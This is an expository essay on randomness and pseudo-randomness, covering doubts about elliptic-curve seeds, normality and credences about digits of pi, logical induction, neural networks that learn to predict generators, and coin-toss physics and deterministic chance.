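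A curve can be weak even if its seed was chosen innocently. In early December 2026 the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than anyone had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified larger curves. Google has nevertheless singled out P-256. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, reports that from March 2027 Chrome will warn users about websites whose certificates depend on an authority that signs with it. kjfriedo, in *Anthropic a OpenAI potvrdili slabiny eliptických kriviek*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that their models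 had found weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography. A day earlier, int08h, in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), could find no public paper explaining what is wrong.

In 2015 the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes defended the seeds by arguing that the NSA could hardly have exploited a weakness that outside researchers then missed for more than 15 years. The news weakens that defence, because outside researchers evidently can miss things for that long. The count of 30 bits depends only on how rare weak curves would have to be, not on how good those researchers are. Valsorda's inference also covers Curve25519, which Bernstein designed without any seed from the NSA. If that inference is correct, the weakness probably has nothing to do with how Solinas obtained his numbers.

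## The digits of pi and what a reasoner with limited time should believe

For 26 years nobody outside the NSA knew what program had printed the NIST seeds, whereas mathematicians have known how to compute π for centuries, yet its digits look just as patternless. The trillionth decimal digit is as fixed as the first, and a large computer can find it. Someone who hasn't computed it or looked it up still seems right to give each of the ten possible digits a credence, or degree of belief, of 1/10. The 1/10 is not a chance, because no chance process produced the digit. Perhaps it comes from how often each digit occurs in π.

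### Normal numbers

A number is normal in base 10 if every block of k digits occurs in its decimal expansion with a long-run frequency of 1/10^k. Each single digit then makes up a tenth of the expansion, each pair such as 27 a hundredth, and so on. Émile Borel proved in 1909 that almost all real numbers are normal. Proving it for a particular number is much harder, unless somebody has built the number for the purpose. David Champernowne did so in 1933 by writing the whole numbers one after another:

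0.123456789101112131415…

*Some results on naive transcendence in the ring of integers* (2026) notes that Champernowne proved that 0.123456789101112..., formed by writing the positive integers in order, is normal in base 10. Its digits are nevertheless easy to predict. The integers with at most ten digits fill the first 98,888,888,889 decimal places, so the trillionth place holds the second digit of 91,919,191,919, which is 1. Anyone who has done this calculation should no longer have a credence of only 1/10 that the digit is 1.

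Champernowne's number also fails the simplest statistical test. By the time the list reaches 999,999, it contains 5,888,889 digits, of which 600,000 are 1s but only 488,889 are 0s, because no number on the list begins with 0. If the digits were drawn by chance, that count of 0s would be about 137 standard deviations below the expected count. The shortage doesn't contradict normality, which concerns only frequencies in the limit.

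The situation is reversed for π, whose digits do well in the tests, but there is no proof. Yasumasa Kanada's team counted how often each digit appears in the first trillion decimals. The least common is 0, with 99,999,485,134 occurrences, and the most common is 8, with 100,000,791,469. Random digits would deviate at least this far from an even split about 9 per cent of the time.

*Can π generate itself?* (2026) uses up to 314 trillion digits of π as the coordinates of points in a square and counts the points within a quarter circle, which should make up π/4 of the total. No finite count can prove that π is normal, and this one is also a very inefficient way to recover π. If each point used twenty digits, there would be about 16 trillion points, and the estimate would typically be wrong in the seventh decimal.

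Mathematicians did not know whether π is normal when Bailey and Borwein published *Pi Day is upon us again…* in 2014. The question was still open in August 2026 and appears to remain so. Google DeepMind's *Normality of mathematical constants* lists the same question as open, in every base, for e, √2, the natural logarithm of 2 and the golden ratio.

The most promising approach treats π as a kind of generator. Start with x = 0. At each step n = 0, 1, 2, … multiply x by 16, add

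r_n = 4/(8n+1) − 2/(8n+4) − 1/(8n+5) − 1/(8n+6),

and keep only the fractional part. By a formula for π that David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe published in the 1990s, x is then almost exactly what remains of π in base 16 after removing the whole part and the first n digits. So π is normal in base 16 if and only if the values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bailey and Richard Crandall conjectured that the values in any sequence of this type either spread evenly or settle near finitely many points. Since π is irrational, the second outcome is impossible, so their conjecture, Hypothesis A, would make π normal in base 16 and therefore in base 2. It would not cover base 10. Bailey told Plus Magazine that the result translates "a heretofore unapproachable problem" into one about chaotic dynamics.

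Even a proof that π is normal would not justify the credence of 1/10, as Champernowne's number shows. The credence also depends on nobody having a quick way to predict the digits of π, and unpredictability is harder to prove than an average. For example, the Liouville function is 1 or −1 depending on whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, implies that the function's first n values add up to little more than √n in size, about as far as n coin tosses stray from balance. Ben Green has also proved that very simple circuits cannot predict the function better than guessing. But Pudlák points out that if no polynomial-time function is correlated with it, then no polynomial-time algorithm can factor integers, and nobody has proved that factoring is that hard.

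### Certainty about every theorem

Standard probability theory doesn't allow a credence of 1/10 that a given digit of π is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A consequence must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian is at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument gives its negation probability 1.

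Someone may know which program a computer is running but not what it will print. They may not have seen the coin toss that determined its input, in which case they need an observation. Or they may know the input but not have had time to work out the result, in which case they only need to think. Probability theory was made for the first kind of uncertainty, and Bayes' theorem assumes that all the thinking is already done.

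I. J. Good recognised this difficulty by 1950, and Leonard Savage discussed bets on remote digits of π in 1967. A common remedy requires a consequence to be at least as probable as its premise only after somebody has proved that it follows. This permits a credence of 1/10 that the digit has a particular value, but also a credence of 9/10.

Not knowing a digit doesn't by itself justify a credence of 1/10 in each possible value either. Someone who has not computed the trillionth prime should still assign a credence of about 1/4 to each of 1, 3, 7 and 9 as its last digit, and zero to the other six digits, because those are the frequencies among large primes.

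### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for every share and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 10 cents for "the trillionth digit of π is a 7" is a credence of 1/10.

Meanwhile, a slow program publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of ordinary arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The traders are also programs, and each one sees the prices so far and must produce its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

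On any given day, a trader's holdings have one possible value for each way of calling sentences true or false that simple logic does not rule out, given the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader that buys one share a day risks a limited sum until the theorem appears, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

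Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that prices in a market that paid out only on proof would reflect provability rather than truth. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents. If a theorem then shows that at least one of the two is true, the holdings, which cost $5, are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence has a proof.

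A sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents complicates the pricing. If a trader bought it at every price below 50 cents and sold it at every other price, no price would balance the trader's orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Under this restriction, they prove that logical inductors exist. Their algorithm runs a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches every day for prices at which the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

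### Why the price approaches the frequency

The theorem that bears on π needs a definition of "pseudo-random" for a reasoner with limited time. Let φ_1, φ_2, … be a list of sentences that the theorem-publishing program will each eventually prove or refute, and let t_i be 1 if φ_i is true and 0 if it is false. A weighting gives each i a number w_i between 0 and 1, such that the numbers add up to infinity. A weighting can pick out the even places, for instance, by giving them 1 and the odd places 0. The list is pseudo-random with frequency p, relative to a class of weightings, if for every weighting in the class

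(w_1·t_1 + … + w_n·t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) → p as n grows.

The relevant class contains every weighting that varies continuously with the prices and that a program can compute in polynomial time from i and the prices up to day i. These weightings resemble von Mises's selection rules, but they are limited to what a program has time to compute.

If the list is pseudo-random with frequency p relative to this class, and a program can write down φ_n in polynomial time, then the price of φ_n on day n approaches p.

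To see why, suppose p = 1/10 and the price keeps returning to 5 cents. A trader can buy whenever this happens. Its purchases are a weighting in the class, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay out. A thousand shares cost $50 and bring in about $100. If the price keeps returning to 15 cents, the trader can sell a thousand shares instead, taking in $150 and paying out about $100. Either way the trader exploits the market, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out.

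The truth of φ_n may not be known until long after day n, and until then the trader's shares in it might be worthless. To limit its possible loss, the trader never holds more than one undecided share in total. In the general proof, the price falls below p − ε infinitely often. Once the trader has bought enough shares, its holdings are worth at least (ε/4)·S − 1 dollars, where S is the number of shares it has bought, and S grows without limit.

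Garrabrant and colleagues use the list of claims "the digit of π at place Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. They don't use the nth digit because a trader has time to compute it on day n. Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and for n = 4 it has far too many digits to write out. If nobody can efficiently pick out places of this kind where 7s are unusually common or rare, the price approaches 10 cents and stays near it until the digit becomes known.

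That "if" is a large assumption, and even a proof that π is normal would not establish it. These places are so rare that π would still be normal if every one of them held a 7. The theorem also concerns only the long run. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices dropped to zero on day 23, so the criterion doesn't rule out a bad credence in any particular digit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

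The theorem does supply the form of a justification. A credence of 1/10 that the trillionth digit is a 7 rests on two claims, that about a tenth of the digits are 7s and that no quick rule picks out places where the proportion is different. Anyone who offers other odds on many uncomputed digits will lose money to a bettor who knows the frequency. The evidence for both claims is experience with hundreds of trillions of digits and the failure of everyone who has looked for a pattern. This seems good enough for betting, though it is not a proof.

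Pudlák constructs something like possible worlds for such credences. They are models of arithmetic in which everything true of the ordinary whole numbers holds, but which also contain infinitely large numbers. One of these numbers, ι, belongs to every model, and each polynomial-time function gives the same value for ι in all of them. The ι-th term of a pseudo-random sequence of 1s and −1s, however, varies between models, and is 1 in exactly half of them by a suitable measure. A reasoner limited to fast computations could not tell the models apart, so 1/2 would be the natural credence that the term is 1. Pudlák calls the result weak because it covers only one number.

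### A predictor with unlimited time

In 1964, Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that would soon stop giving each possible next digit of π a probability of 1/10. It considers every program that might be printing the data, giving a program of p bits a weight of 2^−p. It discards those that the data contradict and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. Suppose that the shortest program for π has 1,000 bits. The hypothesis that all digits are equally likely starts with a much larger weight, but that weight falls by a factor of ten with every digit. Since 10^301 is about 2^1000, the two weights are about equal after roughly 300 digits. A few digits later, the predictor gives each new digit of π a probability close to 1.

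The predictor would treat the generators from the earlier sections in the same way. Once the output was somewhat longer than the code and seed together, it would correctly predict what came next, even for a generator built on AES. But no computer can run the predictor, because its predictions depend on the output of programs that may never finish.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor with unlimited time to compute does at least as well as Solomonoff induction. It gives any string of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff induction gives, and for any factor, there is some string to which it gives a probability larger by that factor. The inductor has a credence of 1/10 in each possible value of a digit of pi only before it has finished computing.

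### Randomness as unpredictability

*Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) defends the view that randomness itself depends on who is predicting, just as a digit can be unpredictable for one reasoner and obvious to another. Eagle applies the word "random" to events and the processes behind them, not to sequences of results. An event, such as the next toss of a coin, is random for a predictor who uses a given theory if knowing the present state does not change its probability. What the predictor can learn from the present state depends on how finely they can measure it and how much they can compute, so a deterministic world can contain random events.

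Eagle argues that Kolmogorov complexity gives the wrong results as a definition of randomness. A single event, such as one pair of animals mating at random, is a sequence of length one, for which incompressibility is meaningless. Tosses of a biased coin are as random as tosses of a fair one, but their record is compressible. An experimenter who wants a random order for a trial can't produce an incompressible string by algorithm or check that a given string is incompressible.

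The objection about bias is the weakest of these. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time should give a record that compresses to about 0.47 bits per toss, and we can call the record random if it compresses no further. The objection about single events is sound, but it shows only that complexity measures something else, a record's lack of pattern. Eagle mentions a similar suggestion by the philosopher John Earman, that complexity is an analysis of disorder.

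In Ronald Fisher's tea experiment, a woman who claims she can taste whether the milk went into the cup first gets eight cups in a random order. The order only has to be unpredictable to her, so it doesn't matter that the experimenters know it and may have used a recipe to make it.

Critics usually object that this makes randomness subjective. Eagle grants that almost everything would be random for a fungus, and nothing for Laplace's imagined intelligence, which knows every force and position. But once the predictor's abilities and theory are fixed, whether an event is random is a matter of fact, and two people who disagree can test who predicts better. The earlier sections took the same position on cryptographic generators, whose output looks random only to observers who lack the seed and have limited time.

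Tim Williamson raised a harder case, in which a weak chess player can't predict a master's moves even though they aren't random. Eagle replies, among other things, that the relevant predictor is a scientific community, not an individual, and the community includes the master. This is hard to reconcile with the tea experiment, where somebody in the same community knows the order of the cups. It would also mean that no cipher's output is random, since somebody always holds the key. It seems better to choose the relevant predictor according to the use. For a cipher this is the attacker, and for a bet on π it is anyone who might take the other side.

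Eagle also rejects the distinction between random and merely pseudo-random sequences. He argues that a sequence designed to pass a chosen set of tests is random in that context, because it supports the same statistical inferences. His argument holds for inferences that depend only on what the tests check. Physicists who used the R250 generator with the Wolff algorithm relied on a property the tests had not checked, and got the wrong energy.

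### Can a frequency do the work of a chance?

In the case of a coin, a well-known rule connects chance with belief. David Lewis called it the Principal Principle in 1980, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* gives it as

C(p | Ch(p) = x and E) = x.

Here C is a reasonable person's initial credence, Ch(p) is the chance of p, and E is evidence that bears on p only through the chance of p. Someone who knows that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads should have a credence of 1/2 in heads, whatever they know about earlier tosses. E cannot include a reliable report of how the coin landed.

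The principle does not help with π. Chances obey the laws of probability, so the chance that the trillionth digit is a 7 is either 0 or 1. Frequencies normally affect credence by way of chance. If 60 per cent of many tosses land heads, this supports the hypothesis that the chance of heads is about 0.6, and that hypothesis then guides bets on the next toss. The frequency of 7s in π cannot support a similar hypothesis, because the chance of a 7 at any given place is 0 or 1.

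A frequency can still guide credence directly if it meets a condition like the one Lewis put on evidence. Any single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. A tenth of all the digits of Champernowne's number are 0s, but a given digit may also belong to the class of first digits of the whole numbers listed in it, none of which is 0. The theorem on pseudo-random frequencies requires the frequency to be the same in every class that a fast program can pick out, which rules out Champernowne's number. Like Lewis's restriction on E for chances, this requirement ensures that the reasoner knows nothing more specific that would change the odds.

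An unknown digit of π still differs from a coin toss. Enough thought about π replaces the probability of 1/10 with certainty, whereas no amount of thought changes the chance of heads on the next toss. Tossing the coin again can also give a different result, but recomputing the digit cannot.

Some philosophers reduce chances to patterns in what actually happens. For Lewis, chances are the probabilities given by the laws in the best overall summary of events. On this view, a particular digit of π still does not have a 1/10 chance of being 7, because the best summary of the digits is a short program that prints them all correctly. A summary that gave each possible digit a probability of 1/10 would be better only for people who cannot run that program far enough.

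### Networks that learn to predict generators

Neural networks can learn to predict some pseudo-random sequences. In 2025 Tao Tao, Darshil Doshi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on linear congruential generators such as RANDU and DRAND48, with multiplier a, added constant c and modulus m. Given the beginning of a sequence whose a and c had not occurred in its training, the network could predict the rest for moduli up to 2^32 if it had trained on the same modulus, and up to 2^16 if the modulus was also new. With new moduli, accuracy rose sharply once the network had three layers.

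The networks had learned to represent numbers by digits based on the factors of the modulus m. When m is a power of 2, this representation exposes an old weakness of these generators. The lowest bit repeats after at most two steps, the lowest two bits after at most four, and so on. The low bits are therefore easy to predict, and they help predict the higher ones. When m was new to the network, it first estimated m from the numbers it had seen.

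Later that year, Tao and Maissam Barkeshli tried permuted congruential generators, or PCGs, which shift, XOR, rotate and truncate the state before output to hide such patterns. Networks with up to 50 million parameters, trained on up to 5 billion tokens, learned to predict the output for moduli up to 2^22, even when the generator output only one bit at a time. For moduli of 2^20 and above, training succeeded only if it included sequences with smaller moduli. The networks also learned to group numbers whose binary digits are rotations of one another, without explicit information that the generators rotate bits.

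The number of outputs a network needed to see before it could predict almost perfectly grew like √m, where m is the modulus. PCGs in practical use have moduli of 2^64 or 2^128. If the rule holds that far, which nobody has tested, a network would need about four billion outputs for the smaller modulus. The results are therefore no threat to PCGs in ordinary simulations, but they show that a general-purpose learner can find structure that the learner's designers did not point out.

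If one-way functions exist, some sequences are also easy to compress but impossible for any efficient learner to predict. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) compares next-token predictors, such as language models, with compression programs. A good predictor always gives a good compressor, because if the predictor assigns probability q to a text, arithmetic coding stores the text in at most log(1/q) + 2 bits.

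The reverse holds only for compressors that preserve alphabetical order. With such a compressor, all texts that begin the same way have codes in one unbroken range. A program can find the ends of that range by binary search, and the size of the range gives the probability of that beginning. Comparing the sizes of the ranges for each possible next token then gives a prediction of the next token.

Without the condition on order, a text can be easy to compress but hard to predict. Suppose a source picks a random seed of 1,000 bits, prints a million bits from a cryptographic generator, and prints the seed at the end. A compressor can store only the seed, which is the best possible result. A predictor that reads from left to right sees the seed only after the million bits, so it can do no better than guess them. Mazor and colleagues prove that one-way functions make such gaps possible, with a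 loss proportional to the length of the text. They also prove that if slightly weaker one-way functions do not exist, any good compressor yields a good predictor.

### Structure and noise for a limited observer

Kolmogorov complexity assigns a low value to the output of every generator with a short seed, whether or not anybody can predict it. Marc Finzi and colleagues, in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose to measure instead what an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

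(length of the program) + (average number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities).

The first term of this minimum, called epiplexity, measures the structure the observer can find. The second, called time-bounded entropy, is what still looks like noise.

For coin tosses, the best program simply assigns equal probability to 0 and 1. This program is very short, and nearly every bit of the sequence counts as entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographic generator has almost the same program length and entropy, although a short program and a short seed produced it.

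To describe a billion 32-bit outputs of the Mersenne Twister from a random starting state, a fast program has to encode only the first 624 in full, since they determine the rest. The time-bounded entropy is therefore only about 20,000 bits, and the epiplexity is roughly the length of that program, perhaps 10,000 bits. For the same amount of output from a generator that encrypts successive integers with AES, the entropy would be close to the full 32 billion bits, assuming AES is as secure as people believe. Time-bounded entropy thus ranks the AES generator as more random, which Kolmogorov complexity could not do.

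Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network and adding up how much its prediction error on each new piece of data exceeds its final error. The error falls as the network learns structure in the data. If it never falls, the data may be noise or may have structure too hard for the network to learn, and the estimate can't distinguish between the two.

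The entropy of π's digits depends on how much time an observer has to compute them. With enough time, the observer can produce the digits with a short program, so their entropy is zero. If the observer doesn't have time to reach the trillionth digit, the best available program assigns each possible value a probability of 1/10, so that digit has an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

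## Coin tosses in a deterministic world

Unlike the trillionth digit of π, the result of a coin toss is the standard example of a chance outcome. But a coin's flight follows Newton's laws, and someone who knew exactly how it left the hand could in principle work out how it would land. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) describes a coin-flipping machine that Harvard engineers built for the statistician Persi Diaconis. If the machine launches a coin in exactly the same way twice, the coin lands the same way both times. The chance that pseudo-random generators imitate may therefore itself come from a deterministic process, with the launch as its seed.

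### From the launch to the landing

In 1986 Joseph Keller analysed a very thin coin that starts heads up, spins end over end, meets no air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it leaves the hand with upward speed u, gravity g brings it back after 2u/g seconds. It lands heads if it has made a whole number of turns, give or take a quarter. For a spin of ω radians per second, the boundaries between heads and tails are therefore

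ω = (2n ± 1/2) · πg/(2u), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

In a toss that lasts half a second, the coin rises about 30 centimetres. If it spins at 20 turns per second, it makes ten turns and lands heads. It lands heads at any rate between 19.5 and 20.5 turns per second and tails between 20.5 and 21.5, and the results keep alternating in bands one turn per second wide. Higher tosses have narrower bands.

Suppose the spin rates of somebody's tosses follow a bell curve centred on 20 turns per second. If the standard deviation is 0.25 turns per second, about 95 per cent of the tosses land heads. If it is 1, the probability of heads is within half a percentage point of 1/2. If it is 2, the probability differs from 1/2 by less than two parts in a billion.

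### Why the shape of the spread hardly matters

The bell curve is not essential. Let f(ω) be any probability density for the spin, and let w be the width of a band. Each heads band has a tails band next to it, and their probabilities can differ only as far as f changes between them. Adding up these differences over all the pairs gives

|Pr(heads) − 1/2| ≤ w · V/2,

where V is the total amount by which f goes up and down. If f has a single peak, V is twice the height of the peak, so the error is at most the width of a band times the height of the peak. It is small whenever no single band has much of the probability.

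Henri Poincaré reasoned in this way about the roulette wheel, and Eberhard Hopf later developed the idea into a general account of why frequencies are stable. It is called the method of arbitrary functions because f can be almost any smooth function. *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* (Mahadevan and Yong, 2011) recounts this history and Keller's argument, in which the coin is exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin. The philosopher Michael Strevens calls the underlying property of such devices microconstancy. The review of *Tychomancy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains it with a wheel of red and black sectors, where half the speeds in every small interval lead to red.

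The method fails for Diaconis's machine because all its launches fall within one band. It would also fail for a person whose spins varied widely but somehow clustered in the bands that give heads.

The method does not rely on the coin's symmetry. Shen considers a lopsided die with a known centre of gravity. The possible launches divide into six sets, one for each face, and these sets are so finely mixed that every moderately small region of launches contains them in nearly the same proportions. In principle, mechanics would therefore determine six unequal probabilities, though calculating them is probably very hard.

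Symmetry can give the wrong answer. John von Neumann is said to have concluded that a coin will land on its edge a third of the time if its thickness is 1/(2√2), or about 0.354, of its diameter. This is correct if every orientation is equally likely. But a coin spinning end over end passes only through the orientations on a circle, because its angular momentum cannot change in flight. Yong and Mahadevan (2010), in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin*, show that the edge must then take up a third of that circle, which requires a thickness of 1/√3, or about 0.577, of the diameter. Their experiments with thick coins agreed qualitatively with their theory.

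### The side that starts on top

Ordinary tosses also make the coin wobble. Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery worked out in 2007 how this affects the odds. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains their model by following an arrow of length 1 that sticks straight out of the side that starts on top. During the flight, the arrow keeps a constant angle ψ to the direction of the angular momentum and circles around it. When it has gone through an angle θ of its circle, the height of its tip above the centre of the coin is

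cos²ψ + sin²ψ · cos θ.

The starting side is on top whenever this height is positive. If ψ is 90°, the coin spins end over end, the first term is zero, and each side is on top half the time. At any other angle the first term is positive and favours the starting side. A vigorous toss makes all values of θ about equally likely, so for ψ between 45° and 90° the probability of landing on the starting side is

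p = 1/2 + (1/π) · arcsin(cot²ψ).

The probability that a tossed coin lands the same way up as it started depends on the angle between its angular momentum and the line perpendicular to its faces. The probability is 0.502 at 85°, 0.510 at 80° and 0.608 at 60°. Below 45° the coin only wobbles and always lands as it started. Diaconis and his colleagues used high-speed films of 27 tosses to predict a probability of about 0.51 for ordinary tosses.

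Testing this prediction requires many tosses. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, report 350,757 tosses by 48 people, who filmed themselves tossing 44 kinds of coin. The coin landed on its starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8 per cent of the time. That count is about nine standard deviations above the number expected from fair, independent tosses. There was no bias towards heads, which came up 175,421 times, or 50.0 per cent.

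The share of same-side landings varied considerably between people, from 48.7 to 60.1 per cent. Without the four people above 53 per cent, the overall figure falls to 50.6 per cent. The share also fell with practice, from an estimated 51.5 per cent at the start to close to 50 per cent after about 10,000 tosses. Bartoš and colleagues suggest that people learn to toss with less wobble, although they can't rule out tiredness or waning attention. The participants knew the hypothesis, so some might have influenced their results, but this seems unlikely to explain a bias so close to the predicted size.

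The differences between people fit the method of arbitrary functions. Small changes in a toss carry θ around its circle many times, so the spread of θ hardly affects the odds. But they change ψ only slightly, so the odds depend on the values of ψ that each person tends to produce.

The bias also makes the record slightly compressible. Within each series, participants started every toss from the side on which the last one had landed, so heads followed heads slightly more often than in fair tosses. A code that exploits this would save about 60 of the 350,757 bits, or about 50 after subtracting the roughly ten needed to state the size of the bias. Fewer than one in 2^50 records of fair tosses could be shortened by that much. For the person with the strongest bias, such a code would save about 80 bits on 2,800 tosses.

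### Digits of the starting point

Ten turns are 20 half-turns, or 10100 in binary. The coin lands heads if the nearest whole number of half-turns is even, so that its last binary digit is 0. The launch conditions determine all the digits. The tosser can roughly control the earlier ones by tossing harder or more gently, but not the last one.

The doubling map is a simpler process that reads off every digit in turn. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and drops the whole part:

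x → 2x mod 1.

Before each step, an observer writes 0 if x is below 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Starting at 0.7, the map goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and back to 0.4, so the record is 101100110…. These are the binary digits of 0.7, because doubling a binary fraction moves its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole part removes the digit just recorded. As with the baker's transformation, any pattern or randomness in the record comes from the starting point.

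A computer can't run this map for long. If the starting value is a multiple of 2^−53, like the fractions that Python's random function returns, it has at most 53 binary digits. Each step removes the first digit and adds none at the end, so x reaches 0 within 53 steps and stays there. A typical program stores 0.7 as a slightly smaller number, which follows the cycle closely at first but reaches 0.5 after 51 steps and 0 after 52. Generators such as RANDU avoid this collapse because they multiply by an odd number modulo a power of two, which loses no information.

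In *Algorithmic Chaos and the Incompressibility Method*, Vitanyi uses Kolmogorov complexity to prove that the doubling map is unpredictable from almost every starting point. Suppose that a program reads the record so far and guesses each next digit correctly 60 per cent of the time. A list with a 1 for every correct guess and a 0 for every wrong one compresses to about 0.97 bits per digit, because 60 per cent of its entries are 1s. The program and the list together determine the whole record, because each digit is the program's guess where the list has a 1 and the opposite where it has a 0. The record would therefore be compressible, but the digits of almost every starting point are incompressible.

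The limit is less strict for finite records. By Vitanyi's estimate, a 500-bit predictor could correctly predict up to about 526,000 digits of an incompressible million-digit record.

The substitution y = sin²(πx) turns the logistic map y → 4y(1 − y), a well-known example of chaos, into the doubling map. On a computer, the logistic map usually doesn't collapse to 0 as quickly as the doubling map, because the computer rounds the result of each step. But the rounding is deterministic, so a 64-bit starting value still fixes the whole record.

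### What a deterministic law cannot add

The bound on the complexity of a generator's output also applies to physical laws. Suppose that a finite string describes the state of a system, and that a program of c bits computes each state from the one before. With this program as the code, the first state x_0 as the seed and the number of steps t as the length, the state x_t after t steps satisfies, apart from a few bits that join the parts together,

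K(x_t) ≤ K(x_0) + K(t) + c.

K(t) is never much more than log t. If a program can also run the law backwards, as with Newton's laws, the same argument bounds K(x_0) in terms of K(x_t). The complexity of the state then cannot change much, however chaotic its motion looks.

The elapsed time contributes very little. Even in units of the Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, the universe is only about 8 × 10^60 units old, and a number of that size takes 203 bits to write.

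A part of a state can be much more complex than the whole. A very short program can generate the list of all binary numbers, which contains every possible record of a million tosses, but specifying where a typical record appears in the list takes about a million bits. Shen considers whether coin tosses could similarly get their complexity from our position in a simple world. He concludes that they could not, because specifying a position in space and time takes far too few bits. Specifying a place in the observable universe in Planck lengths takes only about 600 bits.

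An incompressible record of a million tosses therefore requires either an initial state with about a million bits of complexity or some real indeterminism later. If positions are real numbers, the initial state could easily hold that much, because a single particle's position has infinitely many digits, enough for every toss anyone will ever make. On this view, all the world's randomness was present in its initial state and appears over time as that state evolves under the laws of physics.

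The argument depends on the assumption that a program can compute the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1978 theorem by Paul Humphreys that a deterministic law no program can compute may produce sequences that are random in the sense of von Mises and Church. Nobody has shown that any actual law of physics is of this kind.

Indeterminism does not always involve chance. John Norton described a dome of a particular shape with a ball at rest on top. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever or to start rolling at any moment, in any direction, without a cause. A series of such domes could produce an incompressible record of which balls rolled and which stayed, but the laws give no probability that a ball will start rolling within the next five seconds. Quantum measurement, the better-known candidate for real indeterminism, does come with probabilities.

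### A world with a short seed

Shen adds a third possibility, that the record is compressible. The laws may be simple, and a few thousand bits may describe the initial state. Then every record of a million tosses has a complexity far below a million bits, and nothing in the world is random in Kolmogorov's sense. If the laws expand the initial state as a cryptographic generator expands its seed, no observer with limited computing power would ever discover that the record is compressible.

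This is a large assumption, although by Chaitin's theorem nobody could refute it by proving from ordinary axioms that a long record is incompressible. Cryptographers choose their generators carefully, and a fast test can distinguish the output of most simple rules from random sequences, so there is no particular reason to expect the output of physical laws to pass every such test. The guarantee for cryptographic generators also assumes that whoever runs the test has no other information about the seed, but in Shen's world the observers and their instruments would come from the same seed as the coins.

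Everett (2026), in *Correspondences in Computational and Dynamical Complexity I*, looks for hardness of this kind in physical systems. He asks whether any of 2^n starting points, each labelled by a string of n bits, will land in a given target region after n steps. He calls a system pseudorandom if a program can simulate it efficiently but no polynomial-time program can answer every question in some family of such questions. Rounding the states to finitely many digits removes the randomness that comes from infinite expansions, but not this hardness.

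A proof that such a system exists would also prove that P differs from NP, so no one yet knows whether any system meets the definition. The definition is also weaker than what Shen's world requires, because a problem can be hard for a few starting points and targets but easy for typical ones.

### Can there be chance under determinism?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly held, often without giving an argument, that a coin in the air does not have a 1/2 chance of landing heads if the world is deterministic. David Lewis took this view in 1980. The usual reason is that anyone who knew the laws of nature and the exact state of the world could be certain of the result, so a probability of 1/2 only reflects our ignorance.

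Jonathan Schaffer gave a more precise argument in 2007, based on a link between chance and possibility. If tails has a chance above zero at some moment, then tails must be possible, meaning that there is a possible world with the same laws and the same history up to that moment in which the coin lands tails. But under determinism, two worlds with the same laws and the same history up to some moment never diverge. So if the coin is going to land heads, no such world exists, and the chance of tails is zero.

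Barry Loewer defends deterministic chance using Lewis's own view that chances are part of the best summary of events. The laws of motion alone don't determine how often coins land heads, and the exact initial state of the world would presumably take far too long to write down. Adding a probability distribution over initial states takes perhaps a line, and lets us infer that about half of all tosses land heads and that heat flows from hot things to cold ones. Loewer concludes that the best summary of a world like ours would include such a distribution, even if the laws are deterministic. He also concludes that its probabilities, which depend on what happens in the world and not on what anybody believes, deserve to be called chances.

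This defence would fail in Shen's compressible world. The exact initial state there can be described in only a few thousand bits, so the best summary would include it, and no chances would be left. The inhabitants would still use probabilities because they could never find that summary.

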